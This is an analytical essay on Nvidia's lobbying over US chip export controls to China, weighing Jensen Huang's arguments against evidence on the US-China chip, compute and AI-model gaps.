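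Nvidia gave up its resistance to letting Congress set limits and to tracking chips after sale, but it kept its view that American companies should compete for as much of the world market as the government will allow. The first principle restates the old case for selling abroad in general terms that could cover China. Two days earlier, in remarks to House members, Huang had still argued against a ban on all chip sales to China.

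Some of these concessions cost Nvidia little. Its forecast already assumed no data-centre computing sales in China, so it was giving Congress the power to limit a trade it had just stopped. Fleet Intelligence covers a little over 100,000 data-centre chips. Even at a generous $100,000 for each chip and its share of the surrounding equipment, Nvidia's data-centre revenue for a single quarter is equivalent to sales of more than a million chips. Some of the burden also falls on other companies. In *Nvidia To Use Fleet Intelligence Tool To Combat GPU Smuggling*, Martin (2026) quotes a sales executive at International Computer Concepts, an American supplier with a base in Malaysia, who called the new government rules "another hurdle" for customers who had already passed proper checks.

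Support for a remote access law could cost Nvidia more, because cloud companies buy its chips to serve Chinese customers from other countries. A later administration would also find a law harder to undo than an interim rule.

Huang says his position changed because he learned more. He told the Senate that he "did not see clearly enough, until recently, NVIDIA's place in geopolitics", and that he and the company now better understood how China and others might obtain restricted technology. The changes partly support this explanation. Nvidia's position shifted most on leakage, where new reports of smuggling provided evidence. Huang kept his view that controls spur Chinese chipmakers, on which those reports have much less bearing. If he were simply telling Congress what it wanted to hear, he might have dropped that argument too.

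The timing of Nvidia's overhaul fits outside pressure better than a change of mind about the facts. By June 2026 Warren had written to Nvidia about indictments for smuggling, and Feith had told the Senate that smuggled chips made up a large part of China's computing power. Nvidia announced the overhaul only after its chief executive had lost his job and regained it, the day before congressional hearings. Sinkewicz (2026), in *Nvidia CEO faces fresh questions over chip diversion ahead of Senate testimony*, reported that the Justice Department was also investigating and issued new subpoenas around the time of the Senate hearing. Senators of both parties were threatening to subpoena board members. Harvey Jones, whom Nvidia had just appointed as its first chair, said that "national security dynamics are making major changes in our marketplace", which also sounds more like a response to new conditions.

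Nvidia's description of its past also counts against the idea that it changed its position because it learned it was wrong. In the November announcement, it said it had "always supported first and best access to leading U.S. chips" for American and allied customers. But a year earlier it had fought the bill that would have guaranteed American customers that priority, and had dismissed the problem the bill addressed as imaginary. Nvidia might reply that it favoured the practice and objected only to a badly written law. Still, a company that had learned it was wrong would have more reason to acknowledge its old position than to deny having held it.

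The test of changed interests therefore gives a mixed result. Nvidia's policy demands changed with its interests, as any company's would, and its handling of leakage changed when ignoring it became expensive. Its central claim about the effect of controls didn't change, which is consistent with sincere belief but also with hoping to return to China. The case that commercial pressure shapes Nvidia's assessments will be much stronger if the company uses the comment period on the remote access rule to ask for a higher threshold, or resumes its campaign for China sales when Beijing becomes more willing to buy.

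## The argument that export controls backfire

Nvidia's public case for selling to China goes beyond its own revenue. Huang argues that controls meant to protect America's lead in AI end up shrinking it. In May 2025 he told reporters in Taipei that "all in all, the export control was a failure" (Dyos 2025, *Jensen Huang blasts U.S. curbs on the sale of Nvidia chips*). He defended that view in April 2026 in Dwarkesh Patel's interview *Jensen Huang*, where the two argued about China for 37 minutes.

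The full argument has four premises:

1. China will have enough compute for dangerous uses whether or not America sells it chips.
2. Controls hand the Chinese company Huawei a protected home market and so speed its progress.
3. Selling keeps the world's developers on American chips through lock-in, the cost of switching to another maker's chips and software.
4. Chinese sales pay for American research.

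If all four claims are true, a sale does little harm to American security and brings America customers, developers and research money, so selling leaves it further ahead. Huang made the first three claims to Patel. The fourth comes from other critics of the controls, but it completes his argument.

The first premise matters most. If it fails, every sale strengthens a rival, and the other three must bring in enough to outweigh that.

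### Enough compute anyway

Patel began with Claude Mythos Preview, a model that Anthropic had just announced but was holding back from the public. According to Anthropic, it had found thousands of serious security flaws across every major operating system and browser. Patel asked whether China would threaten American security if it had the chips to train such a model and run millions of copies.

Huang replied that Anthropic had trained Mythos on a "fairly mundane" amount of ordinary capacity, which China has in abundance. He said that China makes 60% of the world's mainstream chips, employs half the world's AI researchers and has empty data centres that already have power. China's most advanced factories use a 7-nanometre process, several generations behind the best in Taiwan, but Huang considers the resulting chips roughly equal to Nvidia's Hopper generation. He said that China can connect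 more of them if they are slower. On this view, AI becomes dangerous at some threshold of compute, and China has "already reached that threshold and beyond".

Patel answered that no single threshold matters, because any extra compute helps. Suppose a laboratory needs 12 months to train a model on the chips it has. With 50% more chips, it would need eight months if the work divides perfectly. Anthropic was giving American companies early access to Mythos so that they could repair their software before others had a similar model, and Patel put that head start at about a month. A four-month change in a rival's schedule could therefore decide whether the companies finish their repairs before the rival has such a model. Once the model exists, the laboratory could also use the extra chips to run 50% more copies of it, and Patel thought a million automated hackers far more dangerous than a thousand.

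Huang's point about energy also weakens his argument against export controls. Cheap electricity lets China tolerate inefficient chips, but a data centre still needs chips, however cheap its power is. The more spare power China has, the more it gains from each imported chip.

Chinese buyers behave as if compute is scarce. Liang Wenfeng, chief executive of the Chinese AI laboratory DeepSeek, said in July 2024 that money had never been his company's problem and that "bans on shipments of advanced chips are the problem". The quotation appears in *DeepSeek, Huawei, Export Controls, and the Future of the U.S.-China AI Race*, from the Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS), a Washington think tank. Liang would have liked the bans lifted, so he had a reason to complain. But by complaining, he also told Washington that the controls were working, which Chinese state media were denying.

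Prices support the same conclusion. By the end of October 2026, sellers in mainland China were asking more than 6 million yuan for a server with eight H200s, about three times the price a year earlier, according to AsiaOne's *Nvidia chips pile up in Hong Kong as China withholds import approval* (2026). The price comes from one anonymous source, and Beijing's own import limits helped push it up. Still, buyers would hardly pay triple if Huawei could supply enough comparable chips. ByteDance, Alibaba and Tencent had also ordered more than 3 million of a less powerful Nvidia graphics card that US rules allow, at a combined sticker price above $35 billion.

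The first premise is therefore plausible only in a weak form. China can probably gather enough chips to train one dangerous model if it gives that model priority. That doesn't mean further chips would make no difference. Huang himself assumes they matter, since he wants "mountains" of Nvidia's newest chips in the United States so that American laboratories stay ahead. By the same reasoning, more chips would help Chinese laboratories catch up.

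In this part of the interview, Huang's claims go furthest beyond the evidence he had. He knew how much Chinese companies wanted his chips, because they had rushed to buy H20s in early 2025. When Patel pressed him on why they still wanted to buy, Huang said Nvidia's chips were better, then added, "of course we're going to send them compute. So what?" After that concession, his case depends on the benefits of selling.

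### A protected market for Huawei

In May 2025 Huang said the controls had given Chinese companies "the spirit, the energy, and the government support to accelerate their development". He said Nvidia's share of the Chinese market had fallen from 95% when President Biden took office to 50% four years later.

The government support, at least, began before the controls. The Information Technology and Innovation Foundation (ITIF), a think tank that shares much of Huang's view, lists China's three national chip funds in *Overly Stringent Export Controls Chip Away at American AI Leadership*. The first, in 2014, was worth 139 billion yuan. The second was 47% larger, at 204 billion yuan, and came in 2019, the year the first Trump administration cut Huawei off from American technology. The third, in 2024, was 69% larger again, at 344 billion yuan ($47.5 billion). The faster growth after 2022 fits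 Huang's premise, but three funds are too few to show that the controls caused it.

The way China spends the money is better evidence for Huang's argument. *The Limits of Chip Export Controls in Meeting the China Challenge*, a CSIS paper by Shivakumar, Wessner and Howell, reports that Beijing used to concentrate on manufacturing because it assumed Western technology would remain available. It now also spends heavily on its own chip research. The controls seem to have prompted this change by proving the assumption wrong.

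But greater effort doesn't always produce faster progress. ITIF cites Huawei's Ascend AI chips as proof that China is closing the gap. The Taiwanese manufacturer TSMC made the first, the Ascend 910, in 2019. After American restrictions forced Huawei to move production to mainland China, Huawei didn't produce the 910B, which was only slightly better, until 2022, the year Nvidia released the H100. Taking three years to make a slight improvement looks more like delay than acceleration. Huawei also reportedly used shell companies to get TSMC to make 2 million components for later Ascend processors, according to CSIS, so part of its apparent progress came from Taiwanese factories.

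Huang also treats two kinds of control as one. The ban on selling chips to China gives Huawei customers, while the ban on selling chipmaking machines limits the number and quality of chips Huawei can have made for them. The most important of these machines use extreme ultraviolet light to print very fine circuits, and only the Dutch company ASML makes them. CSIS's paper on DeepSeek predicts that without them Huawei and its manufacturer, SMIC, will be stuck for many years at 7-nanometre chips, or at best flawed 5-nanometre ones. Huang told Patel that they are "not stuck". ITIF would loosen the controls on chips and keep those on machines, since "it's much easier to control the fishing rod than the fish". Someone who accepts Huang's second premise can therefore still support the controls on machines.

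To show that controls backfired, Huang would need to compare today's China with a China that had bought American chips freely since 2022. Nobody can make that comparison, and Huawei's record sales don't show how China would have done without the controls. CSIS's DeepSeek paper points out that before the controls, leading Chinese firms were already producing more AI patents than American firms and spending nearly as much on data centres. With unlimited American chips, the paper says, they might be ahead by now.

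### What Beijing's refusals show

If American controls are what protects Huawei's market, lifting them should expose Huawei to competition. The United States has tried this twice, and both times Beijing intervened.

When Washington allowed H20 sales again in July 2025, Chinese authorities told companies not to buy the chip, citing security concerns (Brookings, *Ball game's over*, 2026). Washington also approved ten Chinese buyers for the H200, including Alibaba, Tencent and ByteDance, but that chip met similar resistance (AsiaOne, *Nvidia stops shipping US-approved AI chips to China*, 2026). In July 2026 Chinese officials reportedly told some companies they could buy limited quantities for training, possibly fewer than 200,000 chips in total, but wanted them to use Chinese processors for inference where they could.

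Two people familiar with the matter told Reuters that by early November about 600,000 Nvidia H200 chips were in Hong Kong, pending Beijing's permission to enter the mainland. Several large internet companies had each obtained about 10,000. Nvidia stopped shipping later that month, and its interim chief executive didn't explain why.

So for most of the past year it was Beijing that protected Huawei's market. One explanation is that it did so because American policy had proved unreliable. In 2024 Beijing let Chinese firms buy hundreds of thousands of H20s, worth $12–15 billion. It turned against the chip only after Washington had banned it and then reversed the ban. Brookings argues that Beijing refused to rely again on a supply that Washington might cut off. On this account the controls did backfire, and the damage is hard to undo, because no one can guarantee that the next administration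 will honour a new licence.

The other explanation is that Beijing meant to replace American chips anyway, once it had alternatives. As a precedent, Brookings cites China's treatment of Visa and Mastercard, which no American export control had provoked. In the early 2000s China refused to let them handle domestic payments, although their networks were better, so that its own UnionPay could grow. China lost a World Trade Organization case over this in 2012, but Mastercard processed its first domestic transaction there only in 2024, and Visa is still waiting for a licence.

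Beijing probably turned against the H20 partly because it had lost trust in American supply and partly because it had always planned to shelter Huawei. The timing favours the first explanation, but the payment card case shows that Beijing protects domestic firms without being provoked. Neither explanation helps the case for selling chips now. If Beijing has lost trust in American supply, more export licences won't restore that trust soon, and if it always planned to shelter Huawei, licences would never have prevented that.

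Beijing's conduct supports one part of Huang's reasoning. By keeping out better chips, it makes its own AI laboratories wait, and it would have little reason to accept that delay unless it believed that imports would hurt Chinese chipmakers. Its willingness to do so is better evidence of that belief than anything its spokespeople say. The analyst Paul Triolo, whom Brookings quotes, says that large H200 purchases "could slow adoption of domestic alternatives". But Beijing made an exception for training, which shows it thinks American chips still help Chinese laboratories build models, as Patel argues in the dispute over the first premise.

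### How strong is lock-in?

Lock-in starts with software. AI programs depend on short routines that tell a chip how to multiply tables of numbers and move the results. Nvidia's platform for writing these routines, CUDA, comes with years of tested code, and several hundred million Nvidia chips can run it. Engineers who switch to another maker's chip have to rewrite and retune their routines, then debug them in less familiar software. Huang told Patel that when something fails, developers want to know that the fault is in their own code and not in the large body of code beneath it.

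Huang thinks half the world's AI developers are in China. They also produce many of the world's open models. If they build on Nvidia's chips, he argues, their models will run best on Nvidia's chips when people in India, Africa or the Middle East download them. If they build on Huawei's instead, people there will have a reason to buy Huawei chips. "The day that DeepSeek comes out on Huawei first", he said, would be a "horrible outcome" for America.

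Patel objected that Chinese makers now dominate in both electric cars and phones, even though Tesla and Apple had sold excellent ones in China for years. Huang answered, "We are not a car." He is right that the comparison with cars is weak, since drivers can change brands without rewriting any software. Phones are a closer match because they depend on software and outside developers. Apple's presence didn't prevent Chinese rivals from growing, but most of those rivals' customers had never been Apple's, so the example is weak evidence of how hard it is to leave an established platform.

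American laboratories provide a better test of lock-in. Patel noted that Anthropic runs its models on Nvidia's chips, Google's TPUs and Amazon's Trainium. Google trains Gemini on its own chips. Huang didn't deny this, but said that switching takes a lot of work and that models don't run better elsewhere. A company that spends billions on chips can justify using a few hundred engineers' time to gain a second supplier. A small firm that downloads a finished model and wants it to work at once has much more reason to use the same chips as the model's makers. Lock-in is therefore weakest for the large laboratories whose models raise the security concerns.

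China has begun to show how fast a determined laboratory can switch to domestic chips. By June 2026 Chinese companies were widely using them for inference, or running trained models, but Shen (2026), in *Can Chinese silicon replace Nvidia?*, knew of no top Chinese model that had been pre-trained on them. Pre-training, in which a model learns general patterns from a huge mass of data, is more demanding than post-training, which teaches it to follow instructions.

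Post-training was just beginning to move to Chinese chips. That month a team that included Huawei said it had fully post-trained DeepSeek's largest model, V4-Pro, on a cluster of at least 1,000 Huawei chips (Feng, 2026, *Huawei chips refine DeepSeek model in leap for China's AI self-reliance*). The details came from a social media post by the government of Shenzhen, Huawei's home city, which had reason to celebrate the result. The work was substantial, since the model has 1.6 trillion parameters, but the team was refining an existing model.

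DeepSeek went further on 30 September, when it released versions of its core software routines for Huawei's chips. Shan and Patel (2026), in *The Huawei-DeepSeek Symbiosis*, expect DeepSeek to rely mainly on Huawei by 2028 or even 2027. (This is Dylan Patel of the research firm SemiAnalysis, not Huang's interviewer.) In their account, DeepSeek, which "cannot buy the compute it needs", gets chips, and Huawei gets a leading laboratory's help in proving and improving its products. DeepSeek is also helping to shape Huawei's future chips, according to The Information's *How DeepSeek Is Shaping Huawei's AI Chips*.

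DeepSeek plans to train its next model, V5, on Huawei's chips, according to industry sources cited in TechNode's *DeepSeek reportedly plans to train V5 model on Huawei Ascend chips* (2026). *DeepSeek V5 reportedly targets Huawei Ascend 950 training in 2027* (Li, 2026) gives 2027 as the date. On 1 December DeepSeek open-sourced the software it uses to run models on Huawei's chips, so other Chinese developers can now switch to those chips without writing that software themselves. The Chinese state-run Global Times welcomed the release in Chu's *Domestic computing shares rise as DeepSeek open-sources inference code* (2026).

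Huang can fairly say that he predicted DeepSeek's move away from American chips. DeepSeek did the work of switching when those chips became scarce and their supply unreliable, and it might not have done so otherwise. But Nvidia once had 95% of the Chinese market, by Huang's own figures, and DeepSeek still switched before long. Lock-in works only while customers expect to keep buying, so it can't hold companies that have seen the US ban a chip within months and China refuse to let it in. DeepSeek has now done much of the rewriting that switching requires, so there is less lock-in left for new sales to preserve.

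Beijing's policy on the H200 makes the bargain worse for America. It lets in some chips for training but steers inference towards Chinese processors. This gives Chinese laboratories the compute they most need while reserving the larger group of everyday users for Huawei. Huang hopes to keep those users on American chips.

The lock-in argument also conflicts with Huang's first premise. Patel asked how Nvidia's chips could be so much better that they beat Huawei's, yet make no difference to what China can do. Huang replied that people take the only option they have when there is no better one. That explains why Huawei's sales rose, but it doesn't resolve the conflict. The better Nvidia's chips are than Huawei's, the more reason Chinese developers have to stay with Nvidia, but also the more each sale adds to China's compute.

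Huang tried to resolve this by saying that Nvidia's chips are better because they are easier to program, which would mean that selling them gives China convenience rather than more computing power. But Patel had said that Huawei's 910C has a half to a third of the H200's speed and memory, and Huang hadn't disputed it. He said "They use twice as many", which China can do only if it has that many chips available.

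### Do Chinese sales pay for research?

ITIF argues that the American market alone is too small to support leading chip firms, which need worldwide sales to pay for each new generation of chips. Shivakumar, Wessner and Howell at CSIS also list lost research money among the harms of the controls.

The premise makes sense for an industry with high fixed costs. Designing a chip costs the same whether the company sells a thousand or a million, so a larger market supports more research. But money isn't what limits Nvidia's research in 2026. Its total revenue rose sharply in its last full fiscal year even though its sales to China fell. Huang gave the clearest evidence when Patel asked why Nvidia doesn't develop several very different chip designs at once. "Oh, we could", he said. "It's just that we don't have a better idea." He did add that with more money he would put more into the existing design.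 He also said that Nvidia invests in AI laboratories that can't afford its chips, which a company short of research funds would be unlikely to do. His remarks about new designs and these investments deserve more weight than a prepared argument, because they weaken a premise that would help him and he made them while discussing other things.

Nvidia also had more buyers than chips for much of this period. CSIS's DeepSeek paper describes a dinner at which Oracle co-founder Larry Ellison and Elon Musk were "begging Jensen for GPUs", the kind of chip Nvidia sells. In a shortage like that, the controls leave Nvidia's revenue about the same and move compute from China to America. The 600,000 H200s sitting unused in Hong Kong were a waste of scarce capacity if other customers wanted them.

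Shortages do end, however, and Huang told Patel that no bottleneck in chip production lasts more than two or three years, because suppliers build new factories when they see the demand. Nvidia could then fill Chinese orders without giving up other sales, so the revenue would be extra. If demand for AI chips ever falls, a second large market could matter a great deal to Nvidia's research. The premise may already hold for smaller American firms that depend more on China. Still, this is the weakest of the four arguments for selling Nvidia's chips now.

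### Analysts without Nvidia's stake

Huang has an obvious interest in arguing that export controls backfire, so it matters whether people without that interest agree. Several think tanks have accepted parts of his argument, but all of them receive corporate money.

Brookings comes closest to agreeing with Huang on the facts. Its June 2026 commentary agrees that controls pushed China towards its own chips and says that Chinese companies can do without American ones. But it also says that China's models are months behind America's "as a result of export control compute constraints". By that account, the controls do slow China down, which undercuts Huang's first premise. Brookings does not recommend that America try to regain the Chinese market by selling chips there, because it thinks that market is lost for good. It warns against extending controls to other countries, where American firms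 still lead. The commentary put American companies' share of China's AI chip market at "exactly zero", but that figure was out of date by the autumn, when Nvidia was selling H200s there.

Brookings discloses that Google gives it unrestricted donations. Google designs chips that compete with Nvidia's, so it doesn't share Nvidia's interest in H200 sales. But Google is also a large cloud company and could gain from lighter rules on data centres abroad, the policy the commentary argues for most strongly.

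ITIF fully agrees with Huang's conclusion. Two months after its paper on overly stringent controls, its Center for Data Innovation welcomed the return of the H20 in *Allowing Nvidia's H20 Sales to China Strengthens U.S. AI Leadership*. But ITIF's *Our Supporters* lists Nvidia among donors of more than $10,000 in the past year, so ITIF isn't a disinterested source. The list also includes Anthropic, which wants tighter controls, and doesn't give the amount of each company's donation. No evidence shows that a donation changed ITIF's view, and Nvidia may have funded an institute that already agreed with it.

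The two CSIS papers disagree. Shivakumar, Wessner and Howell accept that controls spur China and cost American firms research money, but still think that denying China the most advanced chip technology makes sense for national security. They want the government to add large public investment in American chip research. The DeepSeek paper rejects the claim that the controls made Chinese AI stronger. It notes that every leading laboratory, including the American ones, was already trying to get more from each chip, so the controls don't explain DeepSeek's efficiency. It also argues that DeepSeek's early success owed much to the H800, a chip that Nvidia designed to stay within the first limits and sold legally until October 2023, which would mean that the 2022 controls failed because they were too loose.

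CSIS's *Corporations* lists the chip designer Qualcomm among donors of $250,000 or more and ASML among those giving between $100,000 and $249,999. ASML supplies chipmaking machines and would gain from looser controls, while a call for more public money serves chip companies' interests whether or not the controls remain. The DeepSeek paper's support for controls runs against ASML's interest, which makes that support somewhat more credible. The two papers came from the same institute but reached different conclusions, so its donors can't explain the difference.

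The think tanks agree on a narrower claim than Huang's, that controls gave China a stronger motive to make its own chips. Even the paper that defends the controls says that they can "at best slow and disrupt Chinese efforts, not stop them". The claim about motive is probably true, since both sides accept it. But China could have a stronger motive and still progress more slowly, and only ITIF, which receives funding from Nvidia, concludes that selling advanced chips would leave America further ahead.

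Their agreement is also less independent than it looks, because the analysts draw on the same few episodes, chiefly Huawei's recovery after 2019 and DeepSeek's success in January 2025. ITIF also quotes Huang's statement that China is "right behind us" as evidence of how close China has come. A senator who hears this opinion from both Huang and ITIF may treat it as two separate assessments.

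## How close behind China is

When Huang says China is "right behind us", he could mean any of three gaps. The chip gap is how much more powerful the best American AI chip is than the best Chinese one. The compute gap compares all the AI chips each side makes or has, so it depends on quantity as well as quality. The model gap is how long Chinese laboratories need to match what American models can already do.

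The three gaps differ greatly in size. In late 2025 the best American chip was about five times as powerful as the best Chinese one. Since 2022 the United States has received about seven times as much AI computing power as China. Yet during 2026 the leading Chinese models trailed American ones by only two to eight months, depending on the test. People can therefore make China look close or far behind by choosing which gap to cite.

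### What Huang has said

Huang has made claims about all three gaps, often without saying which one he meant.

| Date | Audience | Statement | What it concerns |
|---|---|---|---|
| September 2025 | A podcast hosted by technology investors | China is "nanoseconds behind" | Chipmaking |
| November 2025 | The Financial Times | China will win the AI race | The whole contest |
| April 2026 | Dwarkesh Patel's podcast | China's 7-nanometre chips are "essentially Hopper" | The best chip |
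| April 2026 | Dwarkesh Patel's podcast | Huawei shipped "millions" of chips in its record year | Total compute |
| April 2026 | Dwarkesh Patel's podcast | America has "100x" the compute of anywhere else | Total compute |

Huang softened the November remark within hours, saying in a statement Nvidia published that China was nanoseconds behind America and that America had to win. He dropped his prediction that America would lose, which was likely to annoy the politicians whose permission Nvidia needed, but kept the claim that China was close, which supported his case for selling there.

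### The best chip

The chip gap is the easiest of the three to check, because Nvidia and Huawei both publish their plans. Chris McGuire, a senior fellow at the Council on Foreign Relations, an American think tank, compared their roadmaps in *China's AI Chip Deficit* in December 2025, soon after the Trump administration approved the H200. Huang had presented Nvidia's roadmap that March, and Huawei had released its own on 18 September. McGuire rated each chip by total processing performance, the measure that the remote access rule also uses.

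Nvidia's best chip was about five times as powerful as Huawei's best, the Ascend 910C. If both companies keep to their plans, the ratio will reach seventeen by the second half of 2027. Huawei doesn't expect to release a chip better than Nvidia's H200 until the last quarter of that year.

Huawei had a strong incentive to make its plans look impressive, so the weaknesses in its roadmap are good evidence. The chips it planned for 2026 have less processing power than the 910C. McGuire thinks this may mean that Huawei's manufacturer is struggling. In *AI Hardware Net Assessment*, a ChinaTalk interview more than two months before the study, he also said the reason may be that the new chips contain only one processor, while the 910C combines two. The exact ratio between Nvidia's and Huawei's chips depends on which ones are compared. In the interview, McGuire put the 2027 gap at 26 times because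 he compared Nvidia's chip with one that Huawei would release the same year.

However, no reasonable pairing of Huawei and Nvidia chips makes the gap small. McGuire told ChinaTalk that Huawei would be about five years behind when it matched Nvidia's H100, which dates from 2022. Huawei's chips may also perform worse than their specifications suggest. On paper, the 910C has about 80% of the H100's processing power, but McGuire reports that DeepSeek's researchers measured it at 60%.

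"Nanoseconds" was a figure of speech, but it implied that the gap hardly mattered, and the evidence available to Huang suggested that it did. He had presented Nvidia's roadmap himself, and Huawei had published its own shortly before he spoke. ChinaTalk's host, Jordan Schneider, went further and said that Huang knew the claim was false. Schneider inferred this from what Nvidia's engineers must have learned by examining Huawei's products. So there is a strong case that Huang's claim was distorted, but a weaker one that he lied.

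McGuire also explained how a chip seller can profit from praising its rival. When the US government banned sales of all chips above a fixed performance level, Nvidia gained nothing by praising Huawei. Officials then began to consider allowing sales of chips slightly better than China's best. Under that policy, the better Huawei's chips appeared, the better the chips Nvidia would be allowed to sell.

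McGuire also has a stake. He spent a decade as a civil servant at the State Department, worked on technology and national security in Biden's White House, and returned to the State Department for the first months of Trump's second term. He did similar calculations in government while it was tightening the controls. If the controls have failed, so has part of his work in government. But anyone can repeat his comparison of the two roadmaps, so readers needn't rely on his word.

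### Total compute

A country with inferior chips can make up for them with numbers, and Huawei says that this is its strategy. McGuire therefore multiplied the number of chips each company makes by the performance of each chip. Nvidia's total was fairly easy to estimate, since Huang had said that the company would make four to five million AI chips in 2025. Huawei's output was much less certain, so McGuire used two scenarios:

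- The median scenario has Huawei making 400,000 chips in 2025, one million in 2026 and two million in 2027. The first figure is the top of the range of public estimates.
- The aggressive scenario doubles every figure, to 800,000, two million and four million.

Even in the aggressive scenario, Huawei's total compute is about 5% of Nvidia's in 2025 and falls to 2% in 2027. Huawei makes more chips each year, but Nvidia's output also grows and its chips improve much faster.

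The sum for 2025 is easy to follow if one counts everything in 910Cs. McGuire assumed that Nvidia made 4.5 million chips, and press reports put about 80% of its production in the Blackwell generation and the rest in the older Hopper generation. A Blackwell is worth up to five 910Cs. A Hopper is worth 1.25, because the 910C has 80% of its rated power. Nvidia's output was therefore equivalent to

3.6 million × 5 + 0.9 million × 1.25 = 19.1 million 910Cs

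Huawei's 800,000 chips in the aggressive scenario are 4% of that. McGuire's figure is slightly higher, probably because not every Blackwell is the most powerful version. If the average Blackwell is as powerful as four 910Cs, the share is 5%.

Huang's "millions" can go into the same calculation. When Patel asked how many chips Huawei had shipped in its record year, 2025, Huang answered, "A ton. Millions." His answer implies at least two million.

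| Huawei's output in 2025 | Where the number comes from | Share of Nvidia's compute |
|---|---|---|
| 200,000 | US Commerce Department | 1% |
| 400,000 | McGuire's median scenario | 2% |
| 800,000 | McGuire's aggressive scenario | 4% |
| 2 million | Lowest reading of Huang's "millions" | 10% |
| 3 million | A higher reading | 16% |

If Huang was right, Huawei was a much more serious manufacturer than McGuire believed, but it still made only about a tenth as much compute as Nvidia. To match Nvidia, it would have needed about 19 million chips.

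Huang was probably wrong, at least about finished AI chips. His figure is at least five times the highest public estimate. According to McGuire, the research firm SemiAnalysis thought Huawei could obtain up to 1.5 million processor dies, the pieces of silicon that go into chips, in 2025. It expected only 200,000 to 300,000 finished chips, because Huawei lacked the fast memory that each one needs. Huang told Patel that China had "plenty" of an older type of that memory. He may have meant dies, since the Taiwanese manufacturer TSMC made nearly three million for Huawei in 2023 and 2024, in breach of US rules. But Huawei's 910C chip uses two dies, and dies can't run a model without memory.

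McGuire's comparison leaves out other chip designers in both countries. He estimates that Cambricon would add about 12% to Huawei's total and Google about 34% to Nvidia's, so including them would widen the gap. However, counting only Chinese-made chips makes the gap look larger than it is. Chinese companies also use American chips that they have bought, smuggled or rented abroad, so McGuire's 5% understates what China can use, though it is a fair measure of what China can make for itself.

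Epoch AI, a research group that tracks computing power and does not sell chips, offers a broader count. According to Bogaart, Mantell and Stewart (2026), in *The Epoch Brief*, about 72% of the world's AI compute since 2022 has gone to the United States and about 10% to China, a ratio of roughly seven to one. China's share excludes the compute that Chinese companies rent in other countries.

Huang's "100x" therefore exaggerated the American lead more than tenfold. He usually stresses China's strength, but here he was arguing that America was too far ahead for chip sales to endanger it. Minutes earlier, he had said "millions" while arguing that China already had all the chips it needed. That number was too high as well, and each exaggeration helped the case for selling when he made it. Honest errors in a heated conversation could produce the same pattern, but anyone relying on Huang for the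 size of the compute gap would have got two badly wrong answers in one interview.

### What 2026 did to the forecasts

Chinese chip factories keep their output secret, so outsiders can't directly compare McGuire's forecast for 2026 with what Huawei shipped. Bloomberg reported in autumn 2025 that Huawei planned to make 600,000 Ascend chips in 2026, twice its 2025 output. That is well below McGuire's median scenario, and would come to about 2% of Nvidia's compute if Nvidia increased its production by half, as he assumed. Asking prices for H200 servers in mainland China had tripled by October 2026, which also suggests that Huawei didn't fill the gap.

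McGuire's other predictions were less accurate. He called Beijing's refusal to admit the H20 "almost certainly a negotiating tactic" to obtain better chips. Washington then approved better chips, and Beijing restricted those too. He also considered a case in which Nvidia exported three million H200s to China in 2026, enough to give China more compute than it could make for itself until 2028 or 2029. In November about 600,000 were still waiting in Hong Kong. McGuire offered the three million as an illustration, but it made the approval look more consequential than it was in its first year. Still, those 600,000 chips are equivalent on paper to 750,000 910Cs, nearly as many as Huawei would have made in all of 2025 under his aggressive scenario.

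### How far behind the models are

Researchers usually measure the gap between Chinese and American models in time. They take the best Chinese model's score on a set of tests and find when an American model first reached it. Most of them compare open-weight models, which anyone can download, with closed models, which companies run on their own machines. This is a rough measure of China's position because the strongest open-weight models are Chinese.

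The shortest recent lags come from broad public tests. In *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?*, Raschka (2026) reports that Kimi K3.1 Pro, from the Beijing company Moonshot AI, scored 337 on 3 December 2026 on an index that combines many tests. Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1 had reached that level 93 days earlier. The best American open-weight model, Amazon's Ergo, was 177 days behind.

The size of the gap depends on when it is measured. Kimi K3.1 Pro was only 64 days behind when Moonshot released its parameters on 4 November, but the lag grows by a day every day until a Chinese laboratory releases something better. A commentator can therefore find a smaller gap just after a Chinese release and a larger one just before the next. An average avoids this problem. Epoch AI found that the best open-weight models had trailed the best closed ones by an average of four months since January 2026.

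Tests also differ in how easily a developer can prepare for them. CAISI, the US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation, evaluated DeepSeek V4 Pro in April 2026 and put it about eight months behind. DeepSeek's own results implied a lag of about two months. CAISI reproduced one of DeepSeek's scores, so the company had apparently not made them up. Most of the difference between the two estimates came from the choice of tests. On a public set of graduate-level science questions, DeepSeek's model scored 90% and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 scored 96%. On an unpublished test that CAISI built, in which models translate software tools into another programming language, DeepSeek's model scored 44% and OpenAI's scored 78%.

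To combine such results, CAISI borrowed a method from school examinations. It treats each model as a student with an ability θ and each task as a question with a difficulty δ, and estimates both from the pattern of right and wrong answers. The chance of success is

p = 1 / (1 + e^−(θ − δ))

so a model has an even chance when its ability equals the difficulty. On CAISI's scale GPT-5.5 scored 1,260 and DeepSeek V4 Pro 800, and every 200 points triples the odds of success. On a task that DeepSeek's model solves half the time, GPT-5.5 should therefore succeed about 93% of the time. A lag of eight months can sound trivial, but it can separate a tool that often fails from one that seldom does.

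CAISI is part of the Commerce Department, which also runs the export controls, so it may have an interest in finding a large American lead. It committed to its tests before seeing the results, which limited its freedom to choose favourable ones. *How far behind are open models?*, an independent analysis of 17 tests, found a similar pattern. Open models lagged by eight to ten months on tests with private questions and by four to six months on tests with public ones.

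China's lag tends to be longer on hacking tests, which are the most relevant to security. In July 2026 CAISI and its British counterpart, the AI Security Institute (UK AISI), published *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026). One test, according to The Decoder, used 41 flaws in the part of the Chrome browser that runs programs on web pages, and measured how far a model could get towards a working attack. Shen (2026) reported in *China's Kimi K3 well behind US rivals in cyberattack ability, study shows* that Kimi K3, the predecessor of K3.1 Pro, scored 32.2%, against an average of 76.2% for the leading American models. Yet Raschka puts the same model only 95 days behind on general ability.

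Two sources without an obvious stake give similar figures for how far open-weight models lag the frontier in hacking. UK AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* put the lag at four to seven months in July, down from six to ten months through most of 2025. In October, Epoch AI's Barry tested a newer Chinese model, GLM-5.3, and found a lag of six to seven months (*Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber*).

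However, Raschka notes that laboratories may have reached the same scores earlier with private models. For example, a comparison of public models in April 2026 would have missed Claude Mythos Preview. Chinese companies may also hold models back.

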